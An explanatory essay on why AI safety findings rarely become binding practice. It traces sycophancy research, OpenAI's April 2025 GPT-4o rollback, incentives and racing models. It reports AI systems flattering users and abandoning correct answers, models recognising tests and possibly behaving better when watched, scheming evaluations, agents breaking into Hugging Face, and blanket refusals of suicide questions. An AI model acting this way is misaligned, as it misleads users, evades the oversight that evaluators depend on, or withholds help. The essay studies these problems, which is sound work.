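# Why AI safety research often fails to change practice

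## What it takes for a safety finding to change practice

AI safety research studies how AI systems go wrong and what people can do about it. Its basic product is the *finding*, a research result about how an AI system can fail or cause harm. Most findings appear as papers, which no one is required to act on. A company can know that its chatbot agrees with users who are wrong and still release the next version using the same procedure as before.

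A safety finding changes practice when someone turns it into an *operational artefact*, which is a test, rule, contract term or legal condition that makes someone act differently. *Conversion* is the process of turning a finding into an artefact that people use, and the *adoption lag* is the time between the finding and its routine use. Four kinds of artefact affect frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability.

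An *evaluation*, or eval, is a repeatable test of what a model can do or tends to do. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it ran the model on a fixed set of messages resembling real user messages and scored the replies for flattery and undue agreement. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's public account of its testing, lists scores of 0.145 for the older GPT-4o and 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5, where lower is better.

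A *stop rule* is a condition, fixed in advance, under which training, internal use or release must halt. OpenAI's frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, applied such safeguards to its GPT-6 Astra model even while only OpenAI staff used it. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added behavioral tests that could block internal use, and it paused any workload that did not comply with the safeguards.

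A *procurement clause* is a contract term in which a buyer requires a safety property, evidence of it, and a remedy if it is missing. For example, a hospital that buys a chatbot for its patients might demand a flattery score for every version it receives and the right to cancel if an update scores worse. A *liability trigger* is a fact that makes a developer or deployer legally responsible for harm once a claimant proves it. For example, a legislature could require a company to pay for an injury if the company released a version that had failed its own test.

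### The five links

All four artefacts need the same things behind them. Conversion runs through five links:

1. A finding. Somebody shows that a system fails in a particular way.
2. A measurable quantity. Somebody turns the failure into a score or a repeatable judgement, so that testers can compare one version of a model with another.
3. A threshold. Somebody fixes the measured level at which a rule requires action.
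4. A named person with a required action. When a model crosses the threshold, a particular person has to delay, repair or withdraw it, and has the authority to do so.
5. A consequence. That person, or the company, loses something if the action does not follow.

Testers need a finding to know what to measure, and without a measurement, a tester who dislikes a model has only an impression to set against a launch date. Without a threshold for blocking a launch, staff can track the measurement without acting on it. In early 2025 OpenAI had evaluations for hallucination (a model's confident invention of facts) and for deception, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff used them mostly to follow progress, not to block launches. If nobody in particular has to respond to a failed test, everyone can leave it to someone else. If the person responsible can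 approve a release despite a failed test and face no consequences, enforcement depends on that person's resolve under launch pressure. In each case, the release goes ahead as it would have without the research, unless someone happens to choose otherwise.

Public anger can make a company reverse a decision within days, even when no threshold requires it to. But such a reversal comes after the release, and it addresses only the faults that users notice.

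### Measuring sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Concern about it arose from how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose which of two replies they prefer. A second model, called the preference model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. If people prefer replies that agree with them, this training rewards agreement, a possibility the researcher Ajeya Cotra raised in 2021.

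Ethan Perez and colleagues tested for this problem in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They gave models prompts in which a user states a view and then asks a question, and the models' answers often followed the user's view. Research cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) also found that this tendency grew with model size, so making models more capable may not fix it.

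A user who announces an opinion before asking about it is a somewhat artificial case, and it left open whether commercial assistants behaved this way in ordinary use. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took up that question with five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and four tests:

- *Feedback.* The assistant comments on a maths solution, an argument or a poem, first with no hint and then after the user claims to like it, dislike it or have written it. GPT-4 judges whether the comments became more positive. All five assistants shifted their feedback towards the user's stated taste, though the text had not changed.
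- *Challenge.* The assistant answers a factual question, and the user then doubts the answer and asks if it is sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants also gave up correct answers about which they had stated high confidence.
- *Suggested answers.* The user offers a wrong answer while professing to be unsure of it. This cut accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected and GPT-4 the most robust.
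- *Mimicry.* The user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet. The researchers used 15 poems that every assistant could identify correctly, and wrote 300 misattributed prompts from them. The assistants frequently analysed the poem under the wrong name without correcting it.

The same researchers then looked for the cause in the training data. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset, had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features (which reply is more truthful, which one matches the user's beliefs, and so on), and fitted a model of the human choice between reply A and reply B:

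$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is −1, 0 or +1 depending on how the two replies compare on feature $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the sum into a probability. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors.

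The effect was modest. No single feature moved the probability by more than about 6%, and the people in the dataset also favoured truthful replies. As Sharma and colleagues used selection or training to push replies towards higher scores from Claude 2's preference model, some forms of sycophancy rose and others fell. Human approval looks like one cause among several, and later work supports this. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 open checkpoints (saved versions of models at different stages of training) and found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, before any training on human preferences. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every checkpoint that had gone through later training.

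These subtleties hardly mattered to a developer in late 2023. The finding and several measures of it existed, and the 2022 and 2023 test sets were free to download, but each company decided for itself whether to run them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in under a year. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward in training. OpenAI later judged that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Training on users' feedback carried the same risk that Cotra, Perez and Sharma had described for paid raters.

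OpenAI did test the update. Its automated evaluations covered maths, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but dealt mostly with malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide. Experienced model designers also talked with the model, which staff call a "vibe check". In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of everyone else. The automated results generally looked good, and the A/B group liked the model. Four employees told the New York Times that users of this version, known inside the company as HH, were also more likely to come back every day (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

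Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether that impression was reason enough to hold back an update with good metrics. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users, and has since called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how much the testers knew, and therefore on why their concerns didn't stop the release. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had opened a channel on the company's internal chat to discuss sycophancy in HH before the release. If OpenAI's account is right, the testers sensed a problem but could not identify it or measure it, and a measurement was what they lacked. If the employees are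 right, the testers had correctly identified the problem but lacked the authority to stop the launch. Both accounts could be partly true.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. Users immediately complained of absurd praise, and Georgetown Law collected reports of worse replies, including one that congratulated a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. This restored the late March version, although Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly described the "last couple of" updates, including that one, as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in maths, science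 and coding. The rollback therefore left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of the same fault.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised better training, more user testing before release and broader evaluations. In a fuller and more candid post-mortem on 2 May, it acknowledged that it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, although sycophancy already violated its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, but none of that work had reached the release process. The company promised to add sycophancy evaluations to that process and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was proxy measures or qualitative signals and A/B tests looked good.

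This last commitment is unusual because it is meant to work without a number. It would have covered the April case exactly, but it depends heavily on the judgment of whoever makes the decision, and OpenAI did not say who that was. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who had authorised the April release and what the performance threshold had been, and noted that OpenAI had arranged no independent check of its fixes.

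Steven Adler, who formerly worked on safety at OpenAI, agreed that the company should have had sycophancy tests, but in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* he asked what such tests would have shown. In the 2023 experiments, optimisation increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others, so the model could have passed a test for one form while another got worse.

### What became of the promises

Tests for sycophancy came in stages. For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. It reported lower sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages. It also reported that in early A/B tests, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, compared with the latest GPT-4o. These are all the company's own figures, but the A/B results come from real conversations, so they are less likely to reflect training to the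 test. GPT-5 came out close to three years after Perez and colleagues published their measurements.

Tests for emotional reliance took longer to arrive. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from late October, introduced evaluations for unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT and for conversations with users who show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. Neither test existed when the August model launched, three months after the company had promised to look harder for problems. When the tests were later run on that model, it scored 0.507 and 0.273, where 1 would mean that no reply broke policy. The version of 3 October scored 0.976 and 0.926. OpenAI built these tests from cases that its models handled badly, so the August scores are a poor guide to average conversations. They do show that a release process can miss a large fault when it has no test for it.

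Outside groups have done some of the checking. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house tests on each other's public models, and *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) lists sycophancy among the subjects. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, mentions two independent studies that found newer models safer. One, by researchers at City University of New York and King's College London, found GPT-5.2 substantially better than GPT-4o. The other, by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, which is the subject of at least 13 lawsuits.

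OpenAI has published evaluations of how closely its models follow the Model Spec, but warns that they give only a "low-resolution view". Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation, argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models follow their specs and describe how they ensure this.

The later links are much harder to see. Neither the sycophancy section of the GPT-5 card nor the October addendum gives a score at which OpenAI would have held the model back, or names anyone responsible for doing so. Outsiders cannot tell from these documents whether a bad sycophancy result has ever delayed a launch. The Astra card describes conduct tests that can now block a model from internal use, but OpenAI introduced them after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and after it saw that Astra might reach OpenAI's highest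 level of cyber capability. The public record shows that OpenAI measures sycophancy and acts on the measurement in training, which has made the models better but would not necessarily stop the next bad update.

### Four explanations

Four explanations compete to account for gaps like this one, and they put the break in different places.

According to the *immaturity explanation*, findings do not change practice because they are not yet measurable or reliable enough to support rules. If so, the process fails at defining a measurable quantity and setting a threshold. Research on sycophancy offers some support for this explanation. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) identifies five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature, none of which tests how people perceive the replies.

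According to the *incentive explanation*, safety findings often fail to change practice because developers lose more by acting on them than by ignoring them. It holds that ignoring a finding lacks consequences, while commercial pressure discourages acting on it. In October 2025, for example, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

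The *organisational explanation* is that the people who know about a finding lack the authority or the channels to act on it. On this account, the process fails at the step where a named person must act, since the Model Behavior team could object to HH but, as far as anyone has reported, could not hold it back.

The *premature-rule objection* is that turning findings into rules too early gives false assurance or invites more risk. Its proponents worry about setting a threshold before the measurement is reliable enough to support it, and they would consider the absence of some links between findings and practice prudent.

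## The view that the findings are not ready to become rules

A rule that can stop a product launch has to hold up when the people behind the launch challenge it. People who hold the immaturity explanation doubt that most findings about alignment (whether a model does what its developers and users intend) could withstand such a challenge. They want a valid measure, meaning one that tracks the harm the rule is supposed to prevent. They also want to know how often the test fails a safe model or passes a dangerous one, and they want a defensible reason for where the threshold is set.

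OpenAI's sycophancy scores show that the fast version of GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o, but they don't measure how much harm its score of 0.052 represents. Without knowing that, a limit of 0.05 is as arbitrary as a limit of 0.10.

Error rates matter more as the number of tests grows. Suppose a model has to pass 20 independent tests, each of which wrongly fails a safe model one time in ten. A safe model would then have an 88% chance of failing at least one ($1 - 0.9^{20}$), and staff would soon get used to explaining failures away.

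### Raters and real use

Someone has to decide which replies count as failures before a test can be scored. If inter-rater reliability is low, meaning that careful raters often label the same reply differently, the score depends on who did the labelling. Even when raters agree, a test can lack external validity, which means its results don't hold in real use.

In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked five developers of safety benchmarks (standardised, usually public evaluations) about both problems. One had built a mental-health benchmark and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. He ran training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring his experts closer to agreement. Another thought that disagreement was part of the subject, since stereotypes differ around the world, and that a benchmark should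 cover the range of views. If she is right, more labelling will never produce the single score that a threshold needs, and somebody will have to choose whose judgement counts.

The interviewees' biggest worries about external validity were that prompts would leak into training data, developers would optimise for the test, and models would all reach top scores. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. Those in industry based their own safety decisions on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) rather than published benchmarks.

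Five people recruited through professional networks and social media can show that these problems occur and how those who face them reason, but not how common the problems are. Their benchmarks also dealt with subjects such as bias and toxicity, on which people disagree more than on whether an agent broke out of its test environment. The evidence on labels is broader. Li, Tang and colleagues cite Cheng Yu and colleagues' 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks, 94% of which disclosed uncertainty about how to label their items.

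According to Business Standard, a paper that Anthropic published on 13 November 2026 makes related complaints about common safety tests. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets an excellent refusal score and may leave a person in distress without help. Single-prompt tests don't catch users who work up to a harmful request over many turns. And a second AI model that grades the replies may pass one that contains dangerous information because it also includes a warning.

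### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It weakens the evidence from a passed test, because a pass is evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would probably have failed. An unsafe model that recognises the test can pass by behaving well during it.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They showed nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from evaluations. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which carry out tasks with software tools.

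Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They chose up to five questions separately for each model, because wording that works well on one can do little better than chance on another. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The two studies used different transcripts, so their scores don't show a trend between 2025 and 2026. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, however, the newest model always scored highest.

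Researchers got these results by asking models whether they were being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. There is also some evidence that models recognize tests unprompted. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming (covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend). Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. It distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7.

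Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. But several teams have shifted safety-relevant behaviour by altering the internal signals associated with this awareness. One of these teams, Hua and colleagues, had first trained its model to behave differently when tested, so its result shows that the problem is possible but is little evidence of how often it arises in ordinary training. The doubt alone can stop a finding from being used. The 2026 paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

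### How many clean trials are enough

Even a test that no model recognises says little about rare failures unless it is very large. Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

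Under what statisticians call the *rule of three*, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If one trial fails, the tester needs roughly 47,000. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is not an especially strict standard, since a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would still fail in 10,000 of them.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Sharma and colleagues' 2023 poem test had 300 prompts, so a perfect score would have put the bound at 1% if the prompts had been independent. But they drew on only 15 poems, and 20 questions about one poem provide less evidence than 20 questions about different poems, so the true bound would have been looser.

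Evaluation awareness makes this worse. Suppose that a model recognises a share $r$ of its tests and always behaves well on those. Only the other trials can reveal anything, and the bound becomes

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

If the model recognises 90% of its tests, 30,000 trials without a failure provide only as much evidence as 3,000, and the tester can claim only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A grader that misses half of all failures has the same effect as halving the sample. A developer can run 30,000 short chats with an automated grader, but it is much harder to run that many tasks when each takes an agent hours.

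### What safety researchers study

Researchers need evidence from real use to learn whether test results hold there. Two counts of the literature suggest that they seldom work with such evidence, although neither count is as clear-cut as its headline result.

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to help classify the papers, and counted 1,178 as safety and reliability research. Separately, they searched titles and abstracts for keywords on high-risk uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation and sycophancy. About 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic ones matched.

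In its summary for general readers, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project wrote that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before deployment. The count does not support that, because the remaining 4% is a share of all corporate generative AI papers, most of which are not about safety. The count also relied on keywords, which show a paper's topic but not the source of its data, so a laboratory study of medical advice would match and a study of ordinary user logs might not. When the project had two language models sort its papers on testing and evaluation, the models classified roughly 15 to 35% as dealing substantively with deployment and left many unclassified.

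*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) addresses the question more directly, because it records what kind of evidence papers used. It covers 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Language models identified 2,182 safety papers from the titles and abstracts. Of these, 94% relied on automated metrics, 0.8% (about 17 papers) drew on deployed systems and 0.4% (about 9) audited a system. Among papers on AI ethics, the last two shares were nearly 5% each. Only 28 safety papers were mainly about scheming, control, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk, although developers set the thresholds in their frameworks largely for dangers of this kind.

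Silva and Oduro's figures have limits. A paper may use deployment data without mentioning it in the abstract. They left out preprints, workshops, journals and industry reports, and so missed much of what companies publish about their products. They also define safety narrowly, classing most work on social bias as ethics. A human reviewer sided with the original labels in 96 of the 131 cases where a second language model disagreed with them. Even if the percentages were off by a factor of two or three, they would still show that researchers measure models far more often than they observe them in use.

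### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose, and backs the argument with evidence. A safety case is meant to help when no single number can show whether the system is safe enough. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their frameworks. Specialists in assurance, the discipline of building and checking such arguments, think AI researchers have adopted the term but left out much of the method.

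In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system, so the hazards they identify shape what they build. AI researchers have mostly proposed to write theirs at the end, to justify deployment with test results. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. They also point to a published AI template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision already made. They still support safety cases for AI, but want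 developers to adopt the whole method.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to do so, and its tests suggested that Gemini did not have both. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument.

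The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said whether the system included tools and long-term memory. They also doubted that harm requires stealth. In 2012 a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million, though nobody had hidden anything. The example shows that ordinary controls can miss a ruinous change, but not that a model that is bad at scheming could get one through on purpose. The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in deployment. They thought that behavioural tests alone cannot justify a high-stakes deployment of a system whose workings nobody can inspect.

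They held the document to the standard of a deployment decision, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as exploratory research. If it was research, some of the gaps are forgivable. Companies that build products on frontier models have even less to work with. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that developers do not share their models' safety cases with customers.

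### Safety margins

The main objection to the immaturity explanation is that other fields made rules without good measurements and allowed for their ignorance with a safety margin. To set a limit for a food additive, toxicologists commonly take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divide it by 100. One factor of 10 allows for people being more sensitive than animals and the other for some people being more sensitive than others, and both are round numbers used because nobody knew the actual differences.

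AI developers already do something similar for capabilities. According to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if a model stays below one, the company can assume its models will not reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. Setting thresholds this way requires a rough idea of how fast capabilities grow, but not a precise measure of danger.

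A margin helps less when a model can conceal the fault. By the formula above, a hundredfold margin would be enough for a model that recognises 99% of its tests, but no margin is enough for one that recognises them all. No one has a good estimate of $r$ either, because EvalDetectBench measures whether models can spot a test when asked, not how often they notice one and behave better because of it. The immaturity explanation is therefore fairly convincing for scheming. A rule would have to rely on something besides passed tests, such as limits on what the model can access.

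This view is much less convincing for sycophancy. A developer can require each new version to score no worse than the one it replaces, without setting an absolute limit or estimating how much harm each point represents. The public test sets of 2022 and 2023 were good enough for this comparison. Steven Adler's worry still applies, because a model can improve on one form of sycophancy while getting worse on another. The developer would therefore have to compare each form separately, which would produce more false alarms. That is a reason for a failed comparison to trigger a closer look before launch instead of an automatic halt, but not a good reason to skip the comparison.

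Waiting for better measures before making rules can also keep the measures from improving. Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed a benchmark developer who had planned to maintain his benchmark but lost the incentive because he never learned whether anyone was using it. Companies own the user logs that would show whether test results hold in real use, and they decide whether outsiders see them. Some of the immaturity may therefore result from having no rules, since no one has had to produce the evidence a rule would require.

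## The view that developers lack a reason to act on the findings

More than 100 people from AI companies, universities and governments met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They also agreed that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so this view is not limited to people outside the companies.

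Image-based abuse is the clearest example. AI tools can turn a person's ordinary photograph into a fake nude, and such incidents have increased greatly. The Singapore group considered the science of preventing this abuse comparatively mature. Developers know how to filter abuse material out of training data, detect fake images and mark images as AI-generated. For detection and marking, the group named standardisation and adoption as the main barriers. One remaining scientific problem is that people who download a model can often remove its safeguards. Companies that run image generators on their own servers do not face this problem, yet the group found that some commercial providers also lacked effective safeguards.

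According to the incentive explanation, developers leave a working method unused because it costs them more than it saves them. The immaturity explanation does little to account for such cases.

### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose a safeguard costs $C$ and lowers the probability of an accident by $\Delta p$. The accident would cost the developer $L_d$ and everyone else $L_o$. A developer that considers only its own interests adopts the safeguard if

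$$C < \Delta p \cdot L_d$$

Society would count everyone's losses and want the safeguard if

$$C < \Delta p \,(L_d + L_o)$$

In an example with invented numbers, a safeguard costs a developer 40 million dollars a year in engineering and delay, and cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 3% to 1%. The accident would cost the developer 500 million and everyone else 4.5 billion. On average the safeguard saves the developer 10 million a year (0.02 × 500 million), less than it costs, so the developer turns it down. It saves society as a whole, including the developer, 100 million a year (0.02 × 5 billion), so society would want it. The developer would adopt the safeguard only if its own loss from an accident reached 2 billion, which is why some people look to liability to shift more of the loss onto developers.

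Nobody in this example is ignorant or reckless. The developer can believe the finding completely and still not act on it.

This explanation is weakened by the fact that a developer can seldom measure $\Delta p$, the reduction in the chance of an accident. If the safeguard lowered that chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would save everyone combined 5 million a year and would not be worth 40 million to anybody. A developer that seems selfish may therefore honestly disagree about the risk, and the incentive explanation works best where the benefit of a safeguard is not in serious doubt.

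The law did little to raise $L_d$ as of July 2026, when Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reviewed it. California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws covering the risks of models that companies use internally, but only California's was in force. The laws require developers to describe how they manage those risks, but set no minimum standard for how well they manage them.

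### Two firms and a shared disaster

Competition makes it harder for a company to be cautious, because a month's delay that would otherwise matter little could drive customers to a rival's newer model.

In another example with invented numbers, two firms can each hold back or race. If both make the same choice, each earns 10. If only one races, it earns 14 and the other earns 5. If either firm races, there is a probability $p$ of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A second racer adds no risk, because the risk depends on the most advanced system. In both tables below, the first number in each cell is the average payoff to the firm on the left.

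With a 10% chance of disaster, the firms are in a *prisoner's dilemma*:

| | Other firm holds back | Other firm races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm holds back** | 10, 10 | 4.5, 12.6 |
| **Firm races** | 12.6, 4.5 | 9, 9 |

Each firm does better by racing, whatever the other firm does. If the other holds back, racing yields 12.6 instead of 10, and if the other races, it yields 9 instead of 4.5. Both firms therefore race and get 9 each, although they would each have got 10 if both had held back. A promise to hold back doesn't help unless there is a penalty for breaking it.

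With a 40% chance of disaster, they are in an *assurance game*:

| | Other firm holds back | Other firm races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm holds back** | 10, 10 | 3, 8.4 |
| **Firm races** | 8.4, 3 | 6, 6 |

Now a firm does best by holding back if it expects the other to hold back (10 against 8.4), but it still does best by racing if it expects the other to race (6 against 3). Either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do, so the firms need a way to check on each other more than they need a penalty. The game changes at $p = 2/7$, or about 29%, where racing alone stops being worth more than 10.

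The economists Fudenberg and Koh found the same change in a much fuller model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). When the risk is low relative to the profits, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. If firms see each other stop immediately, they don't go beyond a definite point, but if they find out too slowly, both may race until the disaster happens.

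Racing is stable in these tables however high $p$ is, because a firm that holds back alone is still exposed to the risk its rival creates. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly bleak result with a model in which the winner gains so much that rivals race no matter how large the shared catastrophe is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful. In their model, firms can change speed at any time and see each other do so. At intermediate risk both racing and restraint can last, but at high risk only restraint does, since a firm that pauses can rely on its rival's interest in avoiding disaster. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built internally. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' profits, and note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about losses to society.

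At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh take the exchange as a sign that AI developers are in an assurance game, where each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But firms in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a general pause, even though each would keep going if its rivals stopped. We can't tell from an interview what a firm would do in that situation, though Amodei's concern about enforcement fits the prisoner's dilemma better.

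*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the prisoner's dilemma applies to the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. It sets out the case for racing as a payoff table with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, then argues that the table may exaggerate the prize and leaves out how racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, racing may not benefit even the side that races. Which game applies matters for policy, because common limits like those proposed in November 2026 would need strict enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma but mainly good monitoring in an assurance game.

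### How the number of teams and their information affect risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of what makes an AI race more dangerous. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$ and otherwise works.

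A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if another team succeeds, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When $\mu$ is large, skill determines who wins and skimping on safety gains little.

When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, the solution takes one step. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. The cost is an extra chance $\varepsilon$ of disaster if it wins, which it does with probability $1/n$. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

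$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

The probability of disaster is therefore $1 - \mu/(en)$, or zero once $\mu$ reaches $en$. It rises with enmity and with the number of teams. The model also has solutions for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

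| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more information makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close. The race is always safest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and $\mu$ is small.

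Adding teams usually increases the risk. The one exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, in which case adding teams reduces the risk. Only weak teams gamble under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 5$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

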